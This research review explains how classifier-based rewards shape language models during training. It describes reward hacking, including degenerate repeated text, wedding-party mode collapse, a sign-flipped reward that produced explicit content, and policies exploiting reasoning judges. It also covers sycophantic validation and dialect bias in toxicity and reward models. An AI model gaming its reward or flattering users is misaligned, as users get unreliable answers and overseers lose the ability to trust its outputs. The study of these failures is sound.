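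Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, decided that the usual sentiment classifier wasn't good enough. They write in an appendix that the default models for the IMdb task produced low-quality text and that the rewards were "somewhat inaccurate", so they switched to GPT-2 Large as the policy and a larger RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier as the reward. They give no error rate, so this is a warning from experienced users rather than a measurement.

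Their experiment also shows how a classifier can shape a policy without supplying a reward during training. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and compared each set of four in all six pairs. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the one the classifier rated more likely to be positive. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Only the order of the scores within a pair matters in this scheme, so a continuation that scores 0.999 is preferred to one that scores 0.998 as strongly as 0.95 is preferred to 0.05. A gap of 0.001 would have almost no effect if the probability itself were the reward, but here accidental differences between two equally warm reviews can influence training, much as they did when a raw logit reward led a policy to write "member member".

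DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL distance from the reference model, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. But the reward was itself the classifier's score, so this doesn't show that readers would find DPO's reviews more positive.

### A reward made from a word list

The simplest sentiment reward uses no trained classifier. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, built one from the VADER word list and used it to train three small language models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue IMDb reviews. A word's valence $V$ is its average rating in that list, on a scale from −4 to +4. The reward for a text $s$ is

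$$r(s)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac15\sum_{w\in s}V(w),\,-10,\,+10\Big)$$

The program adds up the valences of all the words, divides the total by 5 and limits the result to between −10 and 10. Marks and colleagues added the limits because PPO training collapsed without them.

To reach the upper limit, a text needs a total valence of 50. Repeating a single word is enough:

| Word | Valence | Reward per use | Uses needed to reach the limit | Factor applied to the odds per extra use |
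|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3.1 | 0.62 | 17 | 3.5 |
| loved | 2.9 | 0.58 | 18 | 3.2 |
| precious | 2.7 | 0.54 | 19 | 2.9 |
| award | 2.5 | 0.50 | 20 | 2.7 |

The last column applies the formula for the end point of penalised training with $\beta=0.5$, the value Marks and colleagues used. It compares two continuations that are equally likely under the starting model, one containing the word once more than the other. "Award" receives 0.50 even in a complaint that a film didn't deserve one.

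A reward of 10 multiplies a text's odds relative to a neutral text by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Seventeen repetitions of "great" could therefore still dominate the policy's output if the starting model would write them at least about twice in a billion attempts. The limit removes any gain from an eighteenth "great" but does not prevent the first seventeen.

The reward also ignores negation. The full VADER tool has rules for words like "not", but this reward uses only the word list, so the value of "great" is the same in "great" and "not great". Whatever value "not" has, it adds the same amount to both "not great" and "not bad". The difference between the two phrases is then

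$$r(\text{not great})-r(\text{not bad})=\frac{3.1-(-2.5)}{5}=1.12$$

The criticism "not great" gets a higher reward than the mild praise "not bad". With $\beta=0.5$, training would multiply the odds of "not great" relative to "not bad" by $e^{2.24}$, or about 9. The commercial sentiment services that failed CheckList's negation tests made the same kind of mistake, but here we can see it directly in the formula.

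The three policies stayed far below the limit, with average rewards of 1.43, 1.95 and 2.07 over 1,000 completions. A reward of 2 corresponds to a total valence of 10, or roughly three uses of "great" with no negative words to offset them. That total includes the words in the prompt. The KL penalty and the small learning rate probably kept the policies from going further. The runs show that a word list can serve as a reward, but what stronger training on it would favour has to be inferred from the calculation.

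Marks and colleagues tested whether the policies had learned the valences themselves by training simple models, called probes, to estimate each word's value from the policy's internal activity. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of the positive words and 84% to 92% of the negative ones, but their ranking of the words barely matched VADER's. The best rank correlation was 0.093, where 1 would be a perfect match. In one model, the probe estimated "precious" at −0.81 instead of 2.7.

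The estimates were better for words that the policy wrote often. This makes sense because the policy learns only from its own outputs and gets no feedback on words it never uses. But weak probes could also explain the poor match, so the result doesn't show how much of the list the policies had learned.

### A product-review classifier applied to fiction

The film-review tests apply a classifier to the kind of text it was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) came closer to normal off-the-shelf use, where the classifier scores a different kind of text. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its logit to reward continuations of fiction. The policy was a GPT-2 model they had first trained on a collection of books. It read 32 to 64 tokens of a story and wrote 24 more.

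Without a KL penalty, the policy produced gibberish. Both sample continuations of a sentence about a woman's love for a man include "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The words faintly resemble a happy customer's, and the classifier's logit presumably kept rising as they piled up. The two samples are also nearly identical, so the policy had lost variety too. Here, unlike in the film reviews, the classifier gave high scores to text that expresses hardly any sentiment.

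With the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the average reward of an ideal, perfectly trained policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the real policy's reward was still clearly lower than the ideal policy's at the same KL distance. Longer training closed most of the gap. The exponential formula therefore describes the end point of this kind of training, but a typical run may stop well short of it.

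A second policy was trained with a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a worker saw four continuations of a story and picked the most positive and happy one. In separate comparisons, a majority of three labellers preferred this policy's text to that of the policy trained on the review classifier for 77% of 1,024 story excerpts, and to that of the model before fine-tuning for 88%.

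The human choices were noisy. Two workers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even so, five thousand of these choices produced a better reward for this task than the ready-made classifier. One likely reason is that happiness in a story, which depends on what happens to the characters, has little to do with a reviewer's satisfaction with a product.

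The 77% somewhat overstates the advantage, because the same labelling company supplied the workers whose labels trained the reward model and those who judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since a policy may learn to exploit the labellers' habits. Grading a policy with the classifier that trained it carries the same risk.

Even the preferred policy repeated certain devices. In one story opening, three frightened people walk up to the counter in a police station. In three randomly chosen continuations, the constable turns to them with a smile, stands up and smiles, or smiles at them with twinkling eyes. The untrained model's continuations of the same opening contain no smiles. The smiling continuations fit the scene far better than an outburst about a Christmas film would, and a reader who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong with it.

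### The wedding parties

The best-known story about a sentiment reward appears in the online essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), whose author heard it from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's continuation would end up describing a wedding party.

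The prompts all came from a fiction dataset. The stories usually led up to a wedding party plausibly, but at least once the policy ended a story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

The account has no figures or sample texts, and the essay introduces it with "It was something like this". It also doesn't specify whether the reward model was a ready-made classifier or had learned from human comparisons. The essay's author had to correct another part of the text, having wrongly assumed that the model it mainly discusses was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That correction doesn't affect the wedding story, but it's a reason not to rely heavily on a retold anecdote.

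Still, the story is plausible, and a short calculation shows that a KL penalty need not prevent such an outcome. Suppose the starting model writes a wedding scene in a fraction $p$ of its continuations. A new policy writes nothing but wedding scenes, with the same relative probabilities as before. Each of its outputs is then $1/p$ times as likely as it was under the starting model, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac1p$$

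If one in 10,000 of the starting model's continuations is a wedding scene, restricting it to wedding scenes gives a divergence of $\log 10{,}000\approx9.2$. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their human-trained sentiment policy a divergence of 10. Within that limit, a policy could write about the same theme in every output without producing any sentence that the starting model would be unlikely to write, as long as the starting model writes about that theme at least once in about 22,000 continuations.

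Perplexity might not expose such a policy either, because each wedding scene could be fluent. A reader would notice the repetition only by comparing outputs for many different prompts. Training concentrates on one theme because the exponential weighting favours the highest rewards. A sentiment reward gives those to the happiest scenes, and a wedding party may be the happiest scene that fits into most stories.

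The section break is harder to explain by a preference for happy words. The essay suggests that a break helps the policy by freeing it from the constraints of the earlier text, and predicts that breaks would become more common when the prompt doesn't lead naturally to a wedding or with more training. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated this. A simpler explanation is that books contain section breaks, and a few sampled stories with a break and a wedding earned high rewards.

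### A sentiment reward with its sign flipped

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a bug that trained a policy to produce negative sentiment instead of positive. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy's output stayed close to natural language.

The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text rather than sad stories, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run had finished.

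This happened because of the instructions given to the labellers. They had to judge how happy a continuation was by considering the moods of the characters and the narrator, but they also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even when it expressed a positive attitude. The "sentiment" reward therefore measured both happiness and inoffensiveness, and explicit content received the lowest scores. When the bug reversed the reward, the model was trained to produce that content.

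This reward appears to have been learned from human labels, not taken from the Amazon classifier. That classifier was trained on product reviews without any such instruction, so flipping it would more likely have produced complaints. In normal training the extra rule did no visible harm and was probably useful, but it would have been hard to guess from the policy's cheerful outputs that the reward contained it. Rules like this are just as hard to detect in off-the-shelf classifiers, and the people training a policy may never have read the labelling instructions.

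### Rewarding the other speaker's feelings

In a conversation, positive text is often the wrong reply. Suppose a friend describes a bad day. Under VADER, "That sounds dreadful" gets a reward of −0.38 and "That sounds great" gets 0.62. With $\beta=0.5$, training would multiply the odds of the tactless reply over the sympathetic one by $e^2$, or about 7.

Dialogue researchers have therefore tried to derive rewards from the other speaker's reaction. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied reinforcement learning in 2019 to implicit human preferences in dialogue, which people reveal without rating anything. Researchers have since moved from using real people's reactions to using simulated ones.

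Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, to comfort people. Their reward isn't a classifier. It comes from a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, which plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One conversation works as follows:

1. The simulated person opens with a problem, such as stress at university or a quarrel.
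2. The policy replies.
3. The simulator works out in writing how the reply would make this person feel, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. The simulated person answers in keeping with the new mood, and the exchange continues for up to ten turns. It ends early if the score drops to zero or the person's emotional goal is met.
5. The final emotion score, divided by 100, becomes the reward.

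A sympathetic reply that repeats the word "dreadful" can earn a high reward here if the simulated person feels understood. The simulator can also give the same sentence different scores for different people, which neither a word list nor an ordinary sentiment classifier can do.

The table shows average final emotion scores on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations and on a set of everyday chats, along with the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10. Some versions of the policy had to write out their reasoning before each reply.

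| Model | Support score | Support, below 10 | Everyday score | Everyday, below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| After PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| After PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 14% | 83.0 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 | 11% |

On support conversations, the trained 7-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT-4o and beat o3, two of the strongest models on this benchmark in June 2025. In everyday chats it remained about 20 points behind both. Its everyday score still rose by 24 points, so some of what it learned carried over, but its support score rose by 66. The smaller everyday gain could partly reflect a narrow skill, adaptation to the kind of supportive replies the simulator scores highly, or the limits of the model's size.

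The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the same default simulator provided both the training reward and the evaluation scores. Wang and colleagues note that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but those correlations are weaker support for the scores once a policy has trained against the simulator.

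Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" and present them as a way around the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. Each change in the score comes with a written explanation that a researcher can inspect. In mathematics, however, a verifiable reward usually means that a program can check the answer against a known solution, and there is no such solution for how an imaginary person feels. The simulator is also a neural network and can make mistakes that a policy might exploit. Liu and colleagues trained policies on reasoning judges, which also wrote out their reasons, and the policies still exploited the judges.

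Policies trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, general replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", which suit almost any prompt and are rarely penalised. Policies that reasoned first used more varied language and responded more to the particular situation. A required planning step may therefore help reduce stock phrases, though part of the improvement could come from the extra computation it gives the policy for each reply.

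Rewarding a model for the listener's final mood carries a further risk that doesn't arise with film reviews. Someone can feel better after a conversation because they received good support or because the other speaker agreed with everything they said. Wang and colleagues report that training moved the policy away from offering solutions and towards empathy. That shift is often an improvement for a grieving person, but it may not help someone about to make an expensive mistake. The thumbs-up reward that led GPT-4o to validate nearly anything had a similar weakness. The *RLVER* simulator's goals and hidden intentions may protect against this, but only if the simulated person feels worse after empty agreement.

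### A reward for a playful personality

Rewarding a writing style can have similar effects to rewarding a sentiment or emotion. One example is the reward that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins. OpenAI designed it in-house to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality rather than using an off-the-shelf classifier, so the case is evidence about style rewards in general.

The instructions for the personality called for a "playful and wise" mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and didn't mention goblins. Yet the reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. A creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, just as "highly recommend" is an easy way to sound positive. The percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each dataset, but even a small one can add up over many training steps.

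OpenAI first noticed the habit of mentioning goblins through complaints that the model had become overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked to include the word in a check of verbal tics. Each mention was harmless on its own, and the habit didn't show up as a drop in a test score. OpenAI found the cause only later, when it used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same training tasks that didn't.

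OpenAI describes a loop to explain how the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. The reward makes the creatures more common in the policy's outputs, and some of those outputs become examples for later supervised training. The next model then learns the habit by imitation, without any reward. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

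The habit didn't disappear as soon as OpenAI removed the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered mentions of them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them when the model is used in Codex.

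A sentiment or emotion reward could spread in the same way if a company used it to train one product and then trained others on that product's outputs. The OpenAI case doesn't show how often that happens. It was also unusually easy to trace because "goblin" is a rare word. Extra smiles, reassurance or warm recommendations would be much harder to notice because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

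## How bias against dialects and identity terms passes into the model

Errors in a reward do more harm when they fall on the way a group of people writes, or on the words they use for themselves, than when they only add odd quirks to a model's output. Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that is common among African Americans. They do the same with harmless identity mentions, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group.

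These errors begin in the labelled data. Training passes them to the classifier, and anyone who uses that classifier to train or steer a language model can pass them to the language model too.

### How the bias enters the labels

Annotators usually see a short text and nothing about its author. If they don't know African American English (AAE), they may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, or ordinary grammar for swearing. In AAE, for example, "his ass" can mean "him". The resulting pattern of wrong labels is called annotation bias.

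Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether crowd workers label tweets differently when given information about dialect or race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for a separate group who were also told each tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% for a group asked to consider the author's likely race. The race instructions also lowered the share of AAE tweets that workers found offensive themselves, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

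The experiment doesn't settle which labels are right. About three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. Still, a classifier trained on the first group's labels would learn to score AAE noticeably more harshly than one trained on the third group's.

Sampling bias can arise even when every label is right. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so a random sample contains few harmful posts to learn from. Researchers therefore often search for likely abuse, for instance with lists of offensive words. These searches also collect posts that use the words harmlessly.

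Collecting tweets by keyword can heavily over-represent African American English (AAE). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared 1.1 million tweets by users who write mostly AAE with 14.5 million by users of white-aligned English, the usage typical of mainly white neighbourhoods. A reclaimed form of a racial slur appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. AAE tweets make up only 7% of this collection, but they would make up 53% of the results of a search for that word (about 24,750 AAE tweets and 21,750 white-aligned ones). A classifier trained on those results would have plenty of AAE in its training data, but only in tweets that contain the word.

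The labels in common datasets are lopsided. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) compared the labels of tweets in African American English (AAE) with those of other tweets in three datasets.

| Dataset | Number of AAE tweets | AAE tweets labelled toxic | Other tweets labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
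| Founta | 1,265 | 84% | 26% |
| Davidson | 4,878 | 98% | 80% |
| Golbeck | 92 | 50% | 24% |

"Toxic" here covers several original labels, and the gap between AAE and other tweets depends on the label. In the Davidson dataset, annotators labelled 4% of AAE tweets and 6% of other tweets as hate speech, so the whole gap comes from the milder label "offensive". In the Founta dataset, annotators gave the hate label to 21% of AAE tweets and 4% of other tweets.

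The writers of these tweets didn't report their own dialect. A statistical model inferred it from their words, after learning which words are typical of tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Halevy and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.6, and found similar patterns at the usual, stricter threshold of 0.8. Davidson and colleagues point out a problem that a stricter threshold doesn't remove, which is that the dialect model may recognise AAE partly by the same words that annotators treat as abusive. If so, a tweet with the reclaimed slur is more likely both to count as AAE and to have a toxic label, and a few words could produce part of the gap.

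Annotators with more expertise don't obviously solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, but a classifier trained on it still flagged 2.3% of tweets in African American English as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned tweets.

### What classifiers learn from the labels

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, but only 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive.

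The 46.3% figure probably rests on few tweets, because annotators had labelled almost all the AAE in that dataset as offensive. In a test set that Halevy and colleagues drew from the same data, only about 13 of the 502 AAE tweets were labelled non-toxic. But Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on millions of other tweets. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller in another collection, where users had reported their own race and the comparison therefore didn't depend on the dialect model. The averages there were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

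The classifiers also missed a larger share of harmful tweets in white-aligned English than in AAE. Among tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier classified 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as ordinary, but only 4.2% of the AAE ones. Used as a reward, it would therefore tend to penalise harmless AAE and let some hostile white-aligned English through.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that even with perfect annotations, classifiers may learn and amplify a spurious correlation between African American English and abuse. Identity terms are the clearest case of such a correlation, because abusive text often names the group it attacks.

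Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that Jigsaw's early toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments containing a word $w$ that are toxic:

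$$P(\text{toxic}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})\;P(\text{toxic})}{P(w)}$$

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic. The last column of the table gives the result for some other terms. (It is approximate, since the published frequencies are rounded.)

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Share of comments with the term that are toxic |
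|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that learns these averages applies them even when a man describes himself as gay, even though most people who used the word in the data were unlike him.

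Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the overrepresented terms. On made-up sentences that mention identities, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement came from the balancing rather than the extra data.

Later classifiers kept some of this bias. In examples from Resende and colleagues, Perspective gives "You're white" a toxicity score of 0.25 and "You're black" a score of 0.43. Even Detoxify's "unbiased" model gives them 0.25 and 0.89.

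### Bias or a difference in content

A gap in how often a classifier flags two groups of tweets could also reflect their content, since even a perfect classifier would flag one group more often if it contained more insults. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Davidson and colleagues tested the objection by comparing only tweets that share a particular word. They trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on each of five datasets. The table shows the rate at which each classifier gave a label to AAE tweets, divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

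| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the reclaimed slur | Tweets with a common sexist insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Founta, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Founta, hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
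| Waseem, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Most of the gaps shrink a lot when the word is held constant, so differences in vocabulary explain much of the original disparity. That doesn't make the disparity fair. Counting both of its labels, the Davidson classifier flagged more than 99% of the tweets with the reclaimed slur in each dialect. But AAE users write the slur 15 times as often, and typically without hostility, so holding the word constant removes part of the bias that the comparison was meant to measure.

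A better test keeps the meaning constant and changes the dialect. Sap and colleagues took two pairs of sentences from a linguistic study and scored them with the 2019 version of Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%. "What's up, bro!" got 7%, while a greeting in African American English that included a reclaimed slur got 90%. Differences in content can't explain these gaps, but two hand-picked pairs are too few to establish how common such gaps are.

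Resende and colleagues looked for pairs on a larger scale, in transcribed interviews and in YouTube film reviews. For each classifier, they matched the texts it scored as the most toxic or negative 2.5% with texts from the opposite end of the scale, and kept pairs that a language model judged similar in meaning. They then counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE. In the interviews, the worse-scoring text had more AAE expressions in 77% of 243 pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, it had more in 48% of 568 pairs and fewer in 37%.

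Both differences are larger than chance would explain, but the pairs aren't translations. The researchers accepted a similarity of 0.5, where 1 is identical, so two texts on the same subject with opposite opinions could be paired. The dictionary is also a rough measure of dialect. It matched about 480 expressions per interview with white speakers from Ohio and 434 per interview with African American speakers, so it must include many words that everyone uses.

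More persuasively, texts with more AAE expressions still tended to get higher Perspective scores after the researchers controlled for swearing, parts of speech and many other features of the wording. This held for tweets, film reviews and interviews.

Sentiment classifiers can have the same problem. Resende and colleagues give the example of a sentence about friends who are always on the porch and never in the house. Flair, a trained sentiment classifier that scores texts from −1 to 1, gave the mainstream version 0.98 and an AAE version with a reclaimed slur −0.73. VADER, which uses a hand-built word list, gave both versions a negativity score of 0. Such word lists were generally less biased against AAE than trained classifiers, probably because they don't include most AAE expressions.

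In 2018, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested more than two hundred sentiment systems on sentences that differed only in words related to gender or race. Davidson and colleagues summarise the results as showing numerous gender and racial biases. A language model trained on such a system's scores could learn to write about some groups more than others because text about them scores as more positive.

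### Detoxified GPT-2 and African American English

To see what happens to a language model, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made GPT-2 Medium less toxic with four methods, all based on labels from Civil Comments:

- Fine-tuning continues GPT-2's ordinary training, but only on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on GPT-2's internal representations. While GPT-2 writes, the method adjusts those representations in the direction that the classifier scores as less toxic.
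- GeDi uses a second, smaller language model trained on the comments to make tokens less likely if they seem to lead to toxic text.
- Filtering is best-of-n with $n=10$, using a toxicity classifier to pick the continuation.

None of these is reinforcement learning. Only fine-tuning changes GPT-2's weights, and it uses no reward.

The researchers then measured each model's perplexity on existing tweets, which shows how well it could still predict them. For AAE, they used tweets paired with translations into white-aligned English. For identity mentions, they collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "lesbian", "Mexican" or "Jew". They used Perspective to leave out toxic tweets. This probably makes the results milder, because Perspective tends to flag as toxic the same harmless texts that other classifiers misjudge.

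Every method that changed the perplexity raised it on harmless white-aligned tweets, and raised it more on AAE and on identity mentions. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. Perplexity is an average per token, so the difference compounds over a text. The probability of a 20-token tweet with an identity mention fell by a factor about $(4.3/2.1)^{20}$, or 1.7 million, times as large as that for a white-aligned tweet of the same length.

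The gap grew with the strength of detoxification. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on the white-aligned translations. With strong GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's rule for the next token $x_t$ helps explain the size of the effect:

$$p_\omega(x_t)\;\propto\;p_{\text{GPT-2}}(x_t)\;\,p(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)^{\,\omega}$$

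The strength $\omega$ is an exponent, so a large $\omega$ turns a modest difference between the non-toxic probabilities the classifier assigns to two phrasings into a much larger one. The formula for the end point of penalised reinforcement learning has the same form if the reward is the logarithm of the non-toxic probability and $\omega$ stands for $1/\beta$. However, GeDi adjusts one token at a time, while reinforcement learning adjusts whole outputs.

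Xu and colleagues also had people rate the writing. They used the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets as prompts, and each model added 30 tokens. Three crowd workers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic. But more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and every method except fine-tuning made the text less fluent.

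Quality was lower still for AAE prompts on every measure. The biggest drop was in relevance, because all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often with AAE prompts as with white-aligned ones. One prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which at least follows grammatically, and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

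Xu and colleagues blame the models' losses in African American English (AAE) on the correlation between AAE and toxic labels, but admit that a change of domain causes part of the damage. They trained the detoxification methods on comments from news sites and tested them on tweets. Comparing paired tweets, one in AAE and one in mainstream English, doesn't fully solve this, because the AAE version is probably even less like the comments. A model might therefore get worse at AAE after training on any collection of mainstream English. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-2 on random comments would separate the two causes, but they don't report such a control.

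The domain explanation fits GeDi less well. GeDi compares how likely a text is as a toxic comment with how likely it is as a non-toxic one, so unfamiliarity should largely cancel out. If AAE were equally unlikely as either kind of comment, raising $\omega$ shouldn't have widened the gap so much. The result for identity mentions is harder to interpret because those tweets had no white-aligned counterparts and may have covered subjects that are rarer in the comments.

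Avoiding identity terms also causes harm. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They also warn that people who write in African American English may have to switch to mainstream English to get good answers.

### What a toxicity reward would favour

We can estimate how reinforcement learning would treat the same kind of text if the reward were 1 minus the Perspective score, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. "I saw him yesterday" would get a reward of 0.94 and "I saw his ass yesterday" would get 0.05. With $\beta=1$, training would multiply the odds of the mainstream version against the AAE version by $e^{0.89}$, or about 2.4. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor would be about 7,300, and even the milder pair "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you" would give a factor of 7.

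The KL penalty offers rare dialects little protection. If the starting model writes AAE in a fraction $p$ of its outputs and the policy simply stops doing so, the same reasoning as for the wedding scenes gives a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If the starting model writes AAE in 1% of its outputs ($p = 0.01$), a policy that stops writing AAE altogether adds only 0.01 to the divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.001. If each AAE output would have scored 0.89 less than the text that replaces it, the average reward rises by 0.0089, almost nine times the penalty. After an AAE prompt, the starting model might write AAE 80% of the time. The penalty would then be 0.16, but the average reward would rise by 0.71, so the policy would still gain by switching to mainstream English.

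These figures are predictions that assume a gap as wide as the one in the first pair. In ordinary text, many AAE sentences score low enough that the gap is small. A policy might also learn to avoid only the words that raise the classifier's score and keep the rest of the dialect.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

Unlike toxicity classifiers, most current reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, so they might not have the bias in older toxicity data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of these reward models, all with publicly available weights.

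The study used 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer. A program rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE), using ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling words as they sound. A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better answer higher. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

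Some of the new errors affected safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. For the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. A policy trained on this reward could learn to be less careful with people who write AAE, which is a different harm from learning not to use AAE in its own responses.

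Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that reward models gave the same answer in the two dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average. The gap, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the average difference divided by its typical spread), ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which counts as medium to large.

The result changed when the researchers instead used 2,365 texts in African American English (AAE), mostly tweets, paired with mainstream English translations written by people. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference.

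Each test has a weakness that the other avoids. AAE speakers rated the text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect. The human-written pairs are natural, but they had no prompt, and they are tweets, which don't look much like a chatbot's answers. The tests therefore suggest that reward models score rule-translated AAE answers lower and that their treatment of AAE written by people varies from model to model, which is not enough to establish a general bias against AAE.

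The researchers also found that all 17 reward models scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in AAE, whether the prompt was in AAE or mainstream English. Training on any of these rewards would push a policy towards answering everyone in mainstream English, at least if real AAE answers score as low as the translated ones.

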